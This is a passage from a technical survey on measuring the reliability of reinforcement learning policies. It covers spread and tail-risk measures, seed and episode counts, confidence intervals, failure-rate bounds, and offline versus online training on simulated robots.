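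The direction of these measures is easy to get wrong. By the formula, drawdowns are zero or negative, but in Chan and colleagues' plots less positive values are better, which suggests that the plots show drawdowns as positive amounts. If so, the large falls are in the upper tail. Hugging Face's *RL Reliability*, a software version of the measures, computes both tails, and the user chooses between them. Its "online" and "offline" settings refer to during and after training, not to online and offline reinforcement learning.

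In a study of epidemic control, *Domain-Driven Metrics for Reinforcement Learning*, Gaur, Deshkar and colleagues (2025) ranked eight algorithms on the IQR of differences, the CVaR of differences, the CVaR of drawdown and median performance, then added up the ranks. In both experiments for which they published these ranks, each algorithm's ranks on the first two measures sum to nine, so one order is the exact reverse of the other. Together, these two measures therefore did not affect the overall ranking. The likeliest explanation is that the study mistakenly gave the largest drops the best ranks.

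### Differences between runs and between episodes

The other four measures apply IQR and CVaR to training runs and to episodes. For the spread between runs, Chan and colleagues first smooth each training curve, so that rapid fluctuations within a run don't count, and then take the IQR across runs at each evaluation point. For the risk across runs, they take the CVaR of the runs' final scores. After training, they compute the IQR and CVaR of the returns from repeated rollouts of one fixed policy.

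Policies with higher scores tend to have larger spreads, so they normalise the results. They divide the measures taken during training by

$$P_{95} - P_0,$$

the 95th percentile of the algorithm's performance minus its starting performance. For a fixed policy, which has no such range, they divide by the median performance. They then rank the algorithms within each task and average the ranks over the tasks. Ranks make different tasks comparable but hide the size of the differences, so a gap of one rank could mean one point or a thousand.

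Their main experiment compared SAC, TD3, PPO, DDPG (the predecessor of TD3) and REINFORCE (a much older and simpler method) on simulated robots, including Walker2D. They trained each algorithm 30 times per task, for two million steps each time, and ran 30 rollouts of 1,000 steps with each final policy. SAC and TD3 had the best median performance during training and were about equal. SAC was more reliable than TD3 on every measure taken during training, but after training both ranked relatively poorly on IQR and CVaR across rollouts.

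Part of this result may arise because a bad policy can be very consistent, as a walker that always stands still would be. However, the normalisation has the opposite effect, because dividing by a low median makes a weak policy's spread look larger. The scores during training were averages over recent training episodes, with exploration noise, so they may understate short dips. A later section discusses how far the result counts against online training.

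On 60 Atari games, Chan and colleagues compared four variants of the deep Q-network, an algorithm that learns to play from the screen image. One variant, Rainbow, had significantly better median performance than another, IQN, but IQN did better on many of the reliability measures. The comparison used only five runs per game, which is very few for estimating quartiles.

Researchers still use these measures. *Neetyabhas* (2026), a study of simulated public policy, measured the IQR of differences at the beginning, middle and end of training and found that plain TD3 had the lowest spread. Bates and colleagues trained 25 runs per setting and evaluated the final policies for 1,000 episodes. They recommended that others in their field report the spread over time, the spread between runs and the CVaR across episodes.

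Their results also show why none of these measures should be reported without a performance score. One of their rewards was a penalty that applied only when the attacker reached the most important server. On the simulated office network, this reward produced the lowest spread both over time and between runs, because a penalty that seldom applies produces a flat training curve. It also produced the worst defence, with 2.77 machines under the attacker's control.

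Bates and colleagues changed the formula for the IQR between runs in a way that is probably best avoided. They first subtract a mean $\mu$ from each run's score and divide by a standard deviation $\sigma$. If $\mu$ and $\sigma$ come from the same 25 runs, this removes the spread that the IQR should measure. Normally distributed scores would give an IQR of about 1.35, whether the runs differed by one point or by a thousand. Dividing by the range of performance, as Chan and colleagues do, avoids this problem.

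### Rare failures and robust measures

Flageat, Lim and Cully (2023), in *Beyond Expected Return*, use the example of a cooking robot to argue for measuring spread. One policy makes a superb breakfast 85% of the time and burns the eggs the other 15%, or about one morning a week. Another makes a slightly worse breakfast every day. Both have the same expected return, but most people would prefer the second. Flageat and colleagues recommend using MAD to measure the difference.

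MAD can fail on this example. If every superb breakfast scores 100 and every burnt one scores 0, the median is 100. More than half of the mornings score exactly 100, so the MAD is 0. The IQR is also 0, because the 25th percentile is still a superb breakfast. The IQR would rise above 0 once the failure rate reached about 25%, but the MAD would stay at 0 even if the robot burned 40% of its breakfasts. At a failure rate of 15%, the standard deviation is 36 and the CVaR of the worst 10% is 0, the score of a burnt breakfast. If the good breakfasts vary in quality, MAD and IQR are above zero, but they mostly measure that variation.

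Experiments by Flageat and colleagues show the same effect in real policies. They compared SAC, TD3 and evolution strategies on two simulated robots, the four-legged Ant and the running HalfCheetah. An evolution strategy tries many randomly altered copies of a policy and moves the policy's parameters towards those of the copies with higher returns. All five conditions had random starting states, and four also added noise to the actions, the observations, the policy's parameters or the reward, in both training and evaluation. They trained ten seeds per algorithm and ran each final policy 256 times. Each table cell gives the MAD, followed by the mean return in brackets; both are averages over the middle half of the seeds.

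| Robot and noise | Evolution strategy | SAC | TD3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ant, starting state only | 0.31 (5,306) | 1.70 (7,269) | 0.74 (4,796) |
| Ant, actions | 0.87 (4,349) | 119 (6,752) | 108 (5,003) |
| Ant, observations | 0.72 (4,594) | 56 (−184) | 144 (158) |
| Ant, parameters | 0.02 (−18) | 1.74 (−537) | 1.20 (−429) |
| Ant, reward | 0.34 (5,234) | 78 (8,116) | 80 (5,917) |
| HalfCheetah, starting state only | 154 (2,457) | 151 (5,656) | 100 (3,400) |
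| HalfCheetah, actions | 182 (2,213) | 210 (4,701) | 139 (3,462) |
| HalfCheetah, observations | 193 (2,782) | 280 (2,505) | 230 (2,858) |
| HalfCheetah, parameters | 200 (1,562) | 126 (−208) | 174 (315) |
| HalfCheetah, reward | 184 (2,349) | 207 (5,622) | 141 (3,217) |

Flageat and colleagues describe evolution strategies as more reproducible under every kind of noise. The Ant results support this, although with noisy parameters the policy's returns are consistently too low to be useful. On HalfCheetah, however, the plain evolution strategy had a higher MAD than TD3 in four of the five conditions. A second version, trained to keep its returns close together, did better there.

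Measured by MAD, SAC's returns in the first row are almost perfectly consistent, at 1.70 on a mean of 7,269. But the same policies had an IQR of about 89 and a standard deviation of about 770, calculated from figures in their appendix. If returns were normally distributed, that standard deviation would go with a MAD of about 520, so some episodes must have gone very badly wrong. Three returns of zero in 256 episodes would be enough to produce it. The gap between MAD and IQR also supports Chan and colleagues, who prefer IQR because it is better suited to asymmetric distributions.

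Robust measures, which a few extreme values can't change much, are still useful. Suppose a logging error turns one of policy B's returns of 95 into −1,000. The standard deviation jumps from 1.1 to 328, while the IQR rises from 1.5 to 1.75 and the MAD stays at 1. Training scores often form two clusters, one near the starting level and one near the final level, and Chan and colleagues consider the standard deviation inappropriate for such data. Flageat and colleagues add that one outlier can dominate the standard deviation in a small sample.

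An evaluator who wants to know how much ordinary episodes differ should use a robust measure. But a measure that resists outliers will discount a robot's real falls along with logging errors. The best way to tell them apart is to look at the few lowest-scoring episodes, on video if possible. *PC-Gym* (2024), a benchmark for controlling chemical processes, puts less weight on the distinction between robust and non-robust measures and accepts either MAD or the standard deviation as its measure of reproducibility. The user's choice between the two would reverse the ranking of policies A and B.

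### Combining the mean and the spread

People who have to choose one policy often want one number. Flageat and colleagues propose the lower confidence bound,

$$\text{LCB} = \text{mean} - \alpha \times \text{spread},$$

where the user picks $\alpha$ according to how much average return they would give up for consistency. This $\alpha$ has nothing to do with the tail fraction in CVaR. Despite its name, the bound is also not a confidence interval, and comes with no stated probability. Setting $\alpha = 0$ gives the ordinary mean.

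The ranking depends on which measure of spread the bound uses. With $\alpha = 1$ and MAD, policy A scores 95 and policy B scores 94. With the standard deviation, A scores 80 and B scores 93.9. Raising $\alpha$ to give consistency more weight does not correct the MAD ranking. Because A's MAD is zero, a larger $\alpha$ lowers only B's score, so the bound favours A, the policy that fails, by a wider margin.

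On Ant with only the starting state varying, Flageat and colleagues used MAD and set $\alpha$ to 2,000. SAC's bound was 3,646, below the plain evolution strategy's 4,627. At that $\alpha$, a one-point reduction in MAD offsets a loss of 2,000 points of average return, a trade few robot owners would accept. With the standard deviation and $\alpha = 2$, SAC's bound was higher, at 5,722 against 5,202. A published bound should therefore be reported with its $\alpha$, its measure of spread and the mean.

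### Variation in behaviour

Two episodes can have the same return but quite different behaviour. Flageat and colleagues illustrate this with their example of a kitchen robot. If the robot always fetches ingredients by the same route, the person cooking beside it learns where it will be, but if it picks a new route every morning, it could be a hazard even though the meals are equally good.

To measure this, they describe each episode by a list of numbers, such as the fraction of time each foot touches the ground, and compute the distance $D$ between every pair of episodes. Their behavioural MAD is

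$$\text{MAD}_B = \text{median}\,\bigl|D - \text{median}(D)\bigr|.$$

On Ant, the evolution strategy trained for consistent returns also had consistently low values for foot contact. Under a second description, which strings together every state the robot passed through, both evolution strategies were less reproducible.

The formula measures how much the distances between episodes vary, not how large they are. If every episode differs from every other by the same amount, the result is close to 0 even though no two episodes are alike. This is a particular concern for the second description, which has thousands of numbers per episode, because distances between random points tend to become similar when there are many dimensions. The median distance would be a simpler measure, and it would be zero only if most pairs of episodes matched.

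### Matching the measure to the question

The last table is organized by what an evaluator wants to know. Its right-hand column lists what a reader needs to interpret each number.

| Question | Measure | Report with it |
|---|---|---|
| How much do ordinary episodes differ? | IQR across episodes | Mean return and lowest return |
| How bad are the bad episodes? | CVaR across episodes | Tail fraction and number of episodes in the tail |
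| How often does the robot fail? | Failure rate | What counts as a failure, and the number of episodes |
| Which policy offers the better trade between average and consistency? | Mean minus $\alpha$ standard deviations | $\alpha$ and the mean |
| Does the score jump about during training? | IQR of differences | Window length and evaluation interval |
| How large are the sudden drops? | CVaR of differences | Evaluation interval and sign convention |
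| Has the policy lost an ability it once had? | CVaR of drawdown, and the drawdown at the final checkpoint | Evaluation interval and the peak score |
| Would another training run give a similar score? | IQR across runs | Number of runs |
| How bad could an unlucky training run be? | CVaR across runs | Number of runs in the tail |
| Does the robot move in the same way each time? | Median distance between episodes | How the distance describes behaviour |

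## Deciding how many seeds, checkpoints and episodes to run

If an evaluator trains an algorithm five times and runs ten episodes with each final policy, the 50 returns are not independent, because each group of ten comes from a single policy. If one training run goes badly, all ten of its returns will tend to be low, and running more episodes will only measure that policy's performance more precisely.

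### Episodes within checkpoints within runs

The data are nested: each episode belongs to a checkpoint, and each checkpoint to a training run. With one checkpoint per run, the variance of the overall mean is

$$\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}^2}{S} + \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}^2}{S \cdot E},$$

where $S$ is the number of training runs and $E$ the number of episodes per run. $\sigma_{\text{run}}$ is the standard deviation between the true mean returns of policies from different runs, and $\sigma_{\text{episode}}$ is the standard deviation between episodes of one policy. The square root of the whole expression is the standard error. The table works it out for $\sigma_{\text{run}} = 10$ and $\sigma_{\text{episode}} = 20$.

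| Training runs | Episodes per run | Total episodes | Standard error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 10 | 50 | 5.3 |
| 5 | 100 | 500 | 4.6 |
| 10 | 5 | 50 | 4.2 |

Running ten times as many episodes with the same five policies barely reduces the standard error, and no number of episodes could bring it below 4.5. Spreading the original 50 episodes over ten training runs reduces it more. Treating the 50 returns as independent would give a standard error of about 3.1, which is much too small.

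Training runs cost far more than episodes, of course. If one run costs as much as $k$ episodes, the most efficient number of episodes per run is

$$E = \frac{\sigma_{\text{episode}}}{\sigma_{\text{run}}}\sqrt{k}.$$

A million training steps on Walker2D equals 1,000 full episodes, which gives $E \approx 63$ in this example. Time spent updating the networks increases $k$, which raises $E$ slightly.

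Testing each policy on more episodes does not reduce the uncertainty that comes from differences between training runs. *Anchor-and-Harvest Curriculum* (2026) tested three trained policies on Craftax, a game set in procedurally generated worlds, with 10,240 episodes per policy. The standard error of each policy's mean was about 0.19, but the standard deviation between the three policies was 0.57, so the algorithm's average still had a standard error of about 0.33. *When Do Options Help?* (2026) eliminated the error from sampling episodes by studying problems small enough to calculate a policy's expected return exactly, but still used 350 training seeds per condition.

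Evaluating $C$ checkpoints from each run adds a middle term, $\sigma_{\text{checkpoint}}^2/(S \cdot C)$, and also divides the episode term by $C$. This assumes the checkpoints are independent, but neighbouring ones usually resemble each other. *Beyond Temporal Proximity* (2026) handles the nesting correctly by averaging the last 25 evaluations of each run, at 100 episodes each, and then computing the mean and standard deviation of the three seed averages.

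An average over checkpoints describes a typical late checkpoint, but a robot runs only one. In *Temporal-Causal Inference for Reinforcement Learning via Automata Learning* (2026), the returns of two variants of the deep Q-network typically had a standard deviation of 5 to 21 points over the last 20 checkpoints of a run. Scoring each run by its final checkpoint alone increased the spread between seeds for both variants.

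What changes between runs also matters. *Teach it to stop, not just to click* (2026), a study of an agent that operates a computer, trained every combination of three independently collected datasets and eight seeds, in three settings. The seed explained at most 10% of the variance. Most of the variance came from the choice of dataset and from a residual that neither the dataset nor the seed explained, so a seed that did well with one dataset did not reliably do well with the next. Researchers in offline reinforcement learning usually change the seed and keep the same dataset, so their error bars leave out the variation that a newly recorded dataset would add.

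### The developer and the operator

A developer who will train the algorithm again, perhaps on a new robot, needs to know how much the result varies between training runs. The sample size for estimating this variation is the number of runs.

An operator who has installed one fixed policy needs to know only how that policy performs, so the run term drops out. In the example, this leaves a standard error of 2.0 for 100 episodes. The algorithm's published average is a poor substitute for these episodes because, with a standard deviation of 10 between runs, about one policy in 20 will differ from that average by more than 20 points, even if the average is exactly right.

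A company that retrains its policy every month is in both positions. It can test January's policy thoroughly and still know little about February's.

### How many training runs

For years, five runs or fewer was normal. Henderson, Islam and colleagues (2017), in *Deep Reinforcement Learning that Matters*, showed how misleading this can be. They trained TRPO, a forerunner of PPO, ten times on HalfCheetah, changing only the seed, then split the runs into two groups of five and averaged each group. A t-test between the groups gave $p = 0.0016$, even though both had used the same algorithm and settings. Five runs can also be too few to tell whether a large gap between two algorithms is real. On Walker2D, the algorithm ACKTR averaged 44% more than DDPG over five runs each, but the 95% interval for that difference ran from −81% to +112%.

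There are 126 ways to split ten runs into two groups of five, and in some of them the groups will look very different by chance, so the TRPO example shows only that such mistakes can happen. In *How Many Random Seeds?*, Colas, Sigaud and Oudeyer (2018) estimated how often these mistakes happen. They repeatedly drew two groups at random from 42 runs of DDPG and tested whether the groups differed. Because every run used the same algorithm, any difference the test found was a false positive. With five runs per group, tests that should give false positives 5% of the time gave them about 10% of the time with the bootstrap (explained below) and slightly more than 5% of the time with Welch's t-test, which allows the two groups to have different variances.

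Small samples also miss real differences. Colas and colleagues compared two versions of DDPG whose means differed by 1,382 points. The standard deviations between runs were 1,341 and 990. If the true difference was that large, a comparison using five runs of each version had a 51% chance of missing it, and one using ten runs of each had a 19% chance.

The usual formula for the number of runs per algorithm is

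$$n \approx 15.7\left(\frac{\sigma_{\text{run}}}{\Delta}\right)^2,$$

where $\Delta$ is the smallest difference worth detecting. It gives an 80% chance of detecting a true difference of that size with a two-sided test at the 5% level. *What Broke & Why* (2026), a guide to reinforcement learning for language models, reports a standard deviation of about 0.05 between runs and gets 16 runs for a gain of five percentage points, 44 for three points and about 99 for two. It warns against putting the variation between checkpoints, or within one evaluation, into this formula by mistake.

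Fujimoto and colleagues reported a standard deviation of 540 points for TD3 on Walker2D. With that much variation, it takes 19 runs per algorithm to detect a gain of 500 points, and 74 to detect a gain of 250. Many published improvements are smaller than that and rest on five runs.

The standard deviation usually comes from a pilot study. *How to Do Statistical Evaluations in ECE/CS Papers* (2026) suggests about ten seeds for the pilot, but Colas and colleagues recommend at least 20. The larger pilot seems justified, because the formula squares the standard deviation, along with any error in it. In one of their examples, a pilot that underestimated the standard deviation by 40% would lead a researcher to choose 7 runs when 17 were necessary.

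The most useful recent data come from *CRAX* (Tomilin, Boustani and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of simulated robots with safety limits. It runs on graphics processors, which made it practical to train eight algorithms with 20 seeds each on eight tasks, for 500 million steps per run. The team expressed the half-width of the 95% confidence interval around the mean final score as a percentage of that mean, then averaged the percentages over tasks, algorithms, and both reward and safety cost.

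| Training seeds | Average half-width of the 95% interval |
|---|---|
| 2 | about 90% of the mean |
| 3 | 40% |
| 5 | 22% |

Tomilin and colleagues considered the gains beyond five seeds small on most tasks, and used ten for their main results. At ten seeds, the interval's half-width was about 5% on the two easiest navigation tasks but about 30% on three others, including one in which a two-legged walker must avoid hazards on its path. On the hardest tasks, the half-width was still about 30% at 20 seeds, because training occasionally failed to produce a useful policy. On two tasks, the interval was narrower at three seeds than at 20 because the three runs happened to agree, which a researcher could not have detected from the interval alone.

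These percentages are only a rough guide. When the mean safety cost is close to zero, any interval looks wide as a percentage of the mean, and a worst-episode deviation is inflated in the same way. Five seeds with a half-width of 22% are enough to distinguish a good algorithm from a useless one, but not to rank two good ones.

The computing budget is sometimes better used to search for good hyperparameters (settings, such as the learning rate, that the researcher fixes before training) than to run more seeds. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* (2026) found that among the best quarter of settings, changing the hyperparameters moved the score about as much as changing the seed. Outside that group, hyperparameters mattered more than seeds, so extra seeds can't make up for a poor search. Patterson, Neumann and colleagues (2023), in *Empirical Design in Reinforcement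 Learning*, recommend testing the chosen settings on new seeds, since the highest of many noisy averages is usually partly due to luck.

### Paired comparisons

When comparing two policies, as with neighbouring checkpoints, it helps to run both from the same list of starting states and analyse the difference for each state. Checking whether two separate confidence intervals overlap can miss a difference that this paired analysis would detect.

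When episodes end in success or failure, only the starting states where one policy succeeds and the other fails help show which policy is better. Suppose policy A falls from eight states where B walks, and B falls from one state where A walks. If the policies were equally good, a split at least this uneven would occur about 4% of the time. The exact McNemar test calculates this probability. *Why2Speak* (2026) uses this test to compare two conditions on the same examples, but it counts training runs instead of examples when it compares training objectives.

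A single global seed often fails to create the pairing. Patterson and colleagues describe two agents with networks of different sizes. Initialising the larger network uses more random numbers, so the two programs are at different points in the random sequence when the simulator picks a starting state, and the agents start in different states. Giving the agent and the environment separate seeds solves this.

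Researchers can pair training runs in the same way. *Temporal-Causal Inference* gives all its variants the same 50 training seeds and analyses the 50 differences. If the scores of paired runs have correlation $\rho$, the number of runs needed is multiplied by $1-\rho$. A correlation of 0.5 would reduce the 19 TD3 runs above to ten. But Bjorck and colleagues found almost no correlation between runs that shared their initial weights and early experience, so pairing may save very few runs on robot tasks.

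A fixed list of starting states is right for comparing policies, but a developer who keeps improving a policy against the same list may overfit the policy to it. Estimating the final policy's failure rate therefore requires new starting states.

### Confidence intervals from a handful of runs

Papers often report results such as "4,500 ± 300" without defining the 300. It may be a standard deviation, which measures how much runs differ and settles at a fixed value as runs accumulate, or the half-width of a confidence interval, which reflects uncertainty about the mean and shrinks towards zero. *Minute-Scale Training for Microrobot Navigation* (2026) makes this distinction and suggests reporting both when appropriate.

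It calculates the interval as the mean plus or minus $1.96\,s/\sqrt{n}$, where $s$ is the standard deviation across $n$ runs. The multiplier 1.96 is only right for large samples. The t-distribution, which allows for the uncertainty in $s$, replaces it with 12.7 for two runs, 4.3 for three, 2.8 for five and 2.3 for ten. This drop in the multiplier probably explains much of the early narrowing in *CRAX*. Tomilin and colleagues' intervals narrowed by 76% between two seeds and five, compared with the 37% expected from a constant multiplier.

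Developers who care about individual runs may prefer a tolerance interval, which Patterson and colleagues recommend for showing variation. This is a range that contains, for example, 90% of all runs the algorithm could produce, with 95% confidence. Without assumptions about the distribution, an interval at those levels requires at least 46 runs, even if it spans the full range from the worst run to the best.

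The t interval assumes roughly normal scores. The bootstrap avoids this assumption by resampling the data. For nested data it works as follows, as *How Much, Then Where* (2026) describes in its evaluation of language-model agents:

1. Draw as many training runs as there are in the data, with replacement, so that some appear twice and others not at all.
2. Within each run drawn, draw its episodes with replacement in the same way.
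3. Compute the mean, or the difference between two algorithms.
4. Repeat this 10,000 times and take the 2.5th and 97.5th percentiles of the results.

Skipping the first step treats the trained policies as fixed, and the interval then omits all variation between runs.

The bootstrap only resamples the runs it is given. With three runs, it has a 1 in 27 chance of drawing the worst one three times. This 3.7% chance is more than the 2.5% that a 95% interval cuts off at each end, so if the episode noise is small, the interval stretches from the worst run to the best. All three runs land on the same side of the algorithm's true median a quarter of the time, so this interval contains the median only 75% of the time. *How Much, Then Where* has three seeds and acknowledges that its coverage is approximate.

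*Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice* (Agarwal, Schwarzer and colleagues, 2021) found that bootstrap intervals work well with as few as ten runs per game, whereas Colas and colleagues advise against the bootstrap with fewer than 20 runs. The two results are compatible because Agarwal and colleagues combined scores from 26 Atari games, resampling each game's runs separately, so ten runs per game gave them 260 scores. Someone who runs one robot ten times on one task has only ten scores, so the advice from Colas and colleagues applies.

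### Why the interquartile mean hides bad runs

Agarwal and colleagues trained five algorithms 100 times each on those games, then drew smaller samples from the 100 runs to see what a researcher with fewer runs would have concluded. Papers on this benchmark mostly used three to five runs and compared median scores across games. The 100 runs suggested that one published ranking of two algorithms was reversed, and that a reliable median would need 50 to 100 runs.

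Few laboratories can do that many training runs, so "Deep Reinforcement Learning at the Edge of the Statistical Precipice" proposed the interquartile mean (IQM), which drops the lowest and highest 25% of scores and averages the rest. Its confidence intervals are much narrower than the median's, so it can detect the same improvement with far fewer runs. It suits a benchmark of many games, where a few very easy or nearly impossible ones would otherwise dominate the average. Patterson and colleagues asked the people who proposed the IQM, and report that it was originally meant for such benchmarks.

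On a single robot task, the interquartile mean (IQM) leaves out the best and worst quarters of the training runs. Suppose that 16 of 20 runs learn to walk and score 4,500, and the other four never learn and score 300. The mean is 3,660, but the IQM is 4,500, the same as if every run had succeeded. Patterson and colleagues saw failures like this from the deep Q-network in nearly every environment they tried. In one of them, some agents learned to jump off a cliff at the start of every episode. A developer choosing an algorithm for a robot needs to know how often training fails in this way.

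Agarwal and colleagues also recommend plotting a performance profile, which keeps this information by showing the fraction of runs that exceeded each possible score. In the example above, the curve would drop from 100% to 80% at a score of 300 and stay there until 4,500.

### Rare failures

After 50 episodes, the estimate of a policy's mean return can be quite precise while its rate of rare failures remains almost unknown. If a policy falls in 5% of its episodes, a ten-episode evaluation has only a 40% chance of including a fall. If none occurs, the bootstrap can't show how uncertain the failure rate is, because resampling ten successes always gives ten successes.

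The solution is to ask which failure rates are compatible with a clean record. A policy with failure rate $p$ completes $n$ independent episodes without failing with probability $(1-p)^n$. Setting this to 5% and solving for $p$ gives a 95% upper bound of

$$p_{\max} = 1 - 0.05^{1/n},$$

which is close to $3/n$ once $n$ is more than about 30.

| Episodes, none of them failures | 95% upper bound on the failure rate | Chance of seeing a failure if the true rate is 5% |
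|---|---|---|
| 10 | 26% | 40% |
| 30 | 9.5% | 79% |
| 59 | 5.0% | 95% |
| 100 | 3.0% | 99.4% |
| 299 | 1.0% | nearly 100% |
| 2,995 | 0.1% | nearly 100% |

Ten episodes without a failure are therefore compatible with a policy that fails one time in four. Bounding the failure rate below 1% takes 299 episodes without a failure, which is easy in a simulator but may be impractical on hardware. The same bound takes 473 episodes if one of them fails and 628 if two fail.

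The evaluator has to choose the number of episodes and define a failure before testing starts. Restarting the count after a fall is legitimate if a bug has been fixed, because the new count tests a new policy. If nothing has changed, repeated restarts will eventually produce 299 clean episodes from almost any policy that fails 1% of the time. The episodes also need independent starting states. The bound holds only for the conditions they sample, so a policy that never fell on a flat floor may still fall on carpet.

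The same formula works for training runs that fail. In *Temporal-Causal Inference*, none of the 50 runs of one variant learned to reach the second phase of a task in most episodes. The paper gives an interval of 0 to 7.1% for the chance that a new run would. The formula gives an upper bound of 5.8%, because it puts the whole 5% error on one side. With the usual five runs, the bound for an outcome that never occurs is 45%. Patterson and colleagues found a case where about 5% of the deep Q-network's runs scored very badly, so a sample of ten runs had a 60% chance of missing them all.

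A developer can't pool 60 failure-free episodes from each of five training runs and claim a failure rate below 1% for the next policy. If one training run in ten produces a walker that constantly falls, there is a 59% chance that none of the five runs produced one.

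## Comparing offline-trained with online-trained policies

Fujimoto and Gu devised the worst-episode and worst-period deviations to describe a difference they had noticed between offline and online training. Policies from three offline algorithms varied a great deal, both from episode to episode and from one late checkpoint to the next, while policies from online TD3 mostly did not. If this holds in general, it is a problem for anyone who wants to train a robot from recorded data to avoid dangerous practice on the real machine.

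### The 2021 experiment

The experiment used 15 D4RL datasets, covering five types of data for each of three simulated robots, Walker2D, HalfCheetah and the one-legged Hopper. Each of the three offline algorithms extends an online algorithm to keep the policy close to the recorded actions. TD3+BC extends TD3 with the squared penalty described in the background section. CQL and Fisher-BRC both build on SAC. CQL lowers the critic's estimates for actions outside the dataset and raises them for recorded ones. Fisher-BRC first trains a model of the recorded behaviour, then lets the critic learn only a correction to that model.

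Fujimoto and Gu ran CQL and Fisher-BRC with the original developers' code. They trained each offline algorithm five times per dataset, on the schedule described earlier (1 million steps, with ten test episodes every 5,000 steps), and compared the deviations with those of TD3 trained online.

They describe the variation between episodes as typically small for the online policy and surprisingly high for all the offline policies. The offline policies also varied significantly between the last ten evaluations, but online TD3 did not. Both results appear only as bar charts, so later researchers have no exact figures to compare with their own.

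### What the usual table hides

The paper's main results table, like most in this field, shows neither deviation, because it averages each run's last ten evaluations and its ± covers only the differences between seeds. If each of five runs scored 110 in nine of its last ten evaluations and 40 in the other, the table would show 103.0 ± 0.0, which looks steady even though the worst-period deviation is −61%.

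The standard deviations that Beeson and Montana reported also include variation within each seed, which the usual table averages out. On the v2 release of HalfCheetah's medium-expert data, Fujimoto and Gu reported 90.7 ± 4.3 and Beeson and Montana reported 91.5 ± 15.8. Half of that dataset comes from an expert and half from a much slower policy. If the trained robot ran like the expert (about 97 points) nine times in ten and like the slower policy (about 45) the tenth time, it would score 91.8 ± 15.6. Other patterns would also fit Beeson and Montana's figures, but this one would matter to an owner, who couldn't detect it from Fujimoto and Gu's 90.7 ± 4.3.

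### Fujimoto and Gu's explanation

Fujimoto and Gu think random actions are unlikely to explain the varying returns, because TD3+BC trains a deterministic policy and its returns varied too. The effect can therefore occur without random actions, but they may still have contributed to CQL's results, since CQL chose among randomly sampled actions during evaluation.

They attribute this to distribution shift, combined with the offline policy never acting in the environment during training. Suppose the walker in the dataset never leans forward by more than 20 degrees. A trained policy copies the walker's actions with small errors, which in some episodes add up to a lean of 25 degrees. The policy has no data for that posture, so its next action is likely to be worse, and the robot may fall. In another episode, a slightly different starting state keeps the lean under 20 degrees, and the robot walks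 for the full eight seconds. An online policy would have leaned too far many times during training, fallen, and learned from it.

The same reasoning could explain the differences between checkpoints. Each update slightly changes the network's actions in postures missing from the dataset, and there are no examples of those postures to correct the changes. Two checkpoints could therefore agree on nearly every recorded state and still differ in how often the robot falls.

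Fujimoto and Gu offered this as a hypothesis and did not test it in the paper. They also wrote that the effect's appearance in such a simple algorithm proves it to be "a fundamental problem shared by all offline training settings", but results from three algorithms on three simulated robots can't prove a claim about all settings.

### Problems with the comparison

The first difficulty is that a low mean inflates both percentage deviations. TD3+BC averaged only 25.2 normalised points on Walker2D's medium-replay data (v0), and between 1.4 and 11.0 on the three datasets collected by untrained policies, so the percentages for these datasets are a poor measure of how steady TD3+BC's policies are.

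Mediocre data may also produce policies that are always close to falling. Li, Misra and colleagues (2023), in *Survival Instinct in Offline Reinforcement Learning*, plotted the score of every episode in the D4RL data against its length. In Hopper's medium data the two are almost proportional, so the recorded robot's score depended mainly on how soon it fell. A policy that learns to hop like this will have varying returns because it falls at different times. Training online to the same level might produce just as much variation.

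TD3 also learned from a million steps it collected itself, including its own mistakes, while the offline algorithms learned from another policy's steps. TD3+BC also adds a cloning penalty to TD3. Where a dataset contains several ways of walking, this penalty pulls the policy towards their average, which might be an unsteady gait whether the policy was trained offline or online.

A fairer experiment would go roughly like this:

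1. Train TD3 online for a million steps, and save all its data along with regular checkpoints.
2. Train TD3+BC offline on exactly those data, with networks of the same size and the same number of updates.
3. Train TD3+BC online too, which separates the effect of the cloning penalty from the effect of never acting in the environment.
4. Choose checkpoints with similar mean returns, and run them all from the same few hundred starting states.
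5. Report the deviations in points as well as percentages, and count falls separately.

Matching the average return would not be enough when choosing another dataset for the offline algorithm. *An Empirical Study on the Effectiveness of Incorporating Offline RL* (2025) compared two Hopper datasets with similar averages. Most returns in the first were close to the average, while the second also had a small number of very high ones. Cal-QL, a relative of CQL, learned less from the second. The study suggests that a cautious algorithm fails to make use of rare good episodes, although it also gives the size of the dataset as a possible cause.

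Each algorithm would also need equally careful tuning. *JumpStart Your Policy Learning with Lessons from 160,000 Training Runs* compared ten offline and imitation algorithms on 114 datasets, and none was best on all of them. With published settings, BCQ did better on average than IQL across 49 datasets, but after tuning IQL was ahead. Since tuning can reverse the order of two algorithms' averages, it can probably also reverse the order of their deviations.

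### Returns over 1,000 episodes

*Robustness Evaluation of Offline Reinforcement Learning for Robot Control Against Action Perturbations* (Ayabe, Otomo and colleagues, 2024) probably has the closest published figures to a direct comparison. The paper is about faulty joints, but it also includes results for every policy over 1,000 episodes without faults. The table shows the mean return and standard deviation from those episodes, with the standard deviation as a percentage of the mean in brackets.

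| Training | Hopper | HalfCheetah | Ant |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO, online | 2,529 ± 109 (4%) | 6,822 ± 32 (0.5%) | 5,698 ± 989 (17%) |
| SAC, online | 3,148 ± 746 (24%) | 7,664 ± 58 (0.8%) | 6,070 ± 890 (15%) |
| TD3, online | 3,439 ± 2 (0.1%) | 7,076 ± 289 (4%) | 5,154 ± 1,100 (21%) |
| BCQ, expert data | 2,371 ± 449 (19%) | 11,414 ± 1,406 (12%) | 4,511 ± 1,568 (35%) |
| IQL, expert data | 1,631 ± 597 (37%) | 9,316 ± 2,214 (24%) | 4,175 ± 1,546 (37%) |
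| TD3+BC, expert data | 3,597 ± 93 (3%) | 11,713 ± 421 (4%) | 4,715 ± 1,676 (36%) |
| TD3+BC, medium-expert data | 3,059 ± 867 (28%) | 11,729 ± 724 (6%) | 4,588 ± 1,718 (37%) |
| TD3+BC, medium data | 1,969 ± 398 (20%) | 5,739 ± 81 (1%) | 4,194 ± 1,294 (31%) |

The Hopper column shows the same pattern that Fujimoto and Gu found. TD3 and TD3+BC have similar means, but the standard deviation of TD3+BC, the offline policy, is nearly fifty times as large. On Ant, every offline policy varied more than every online one.

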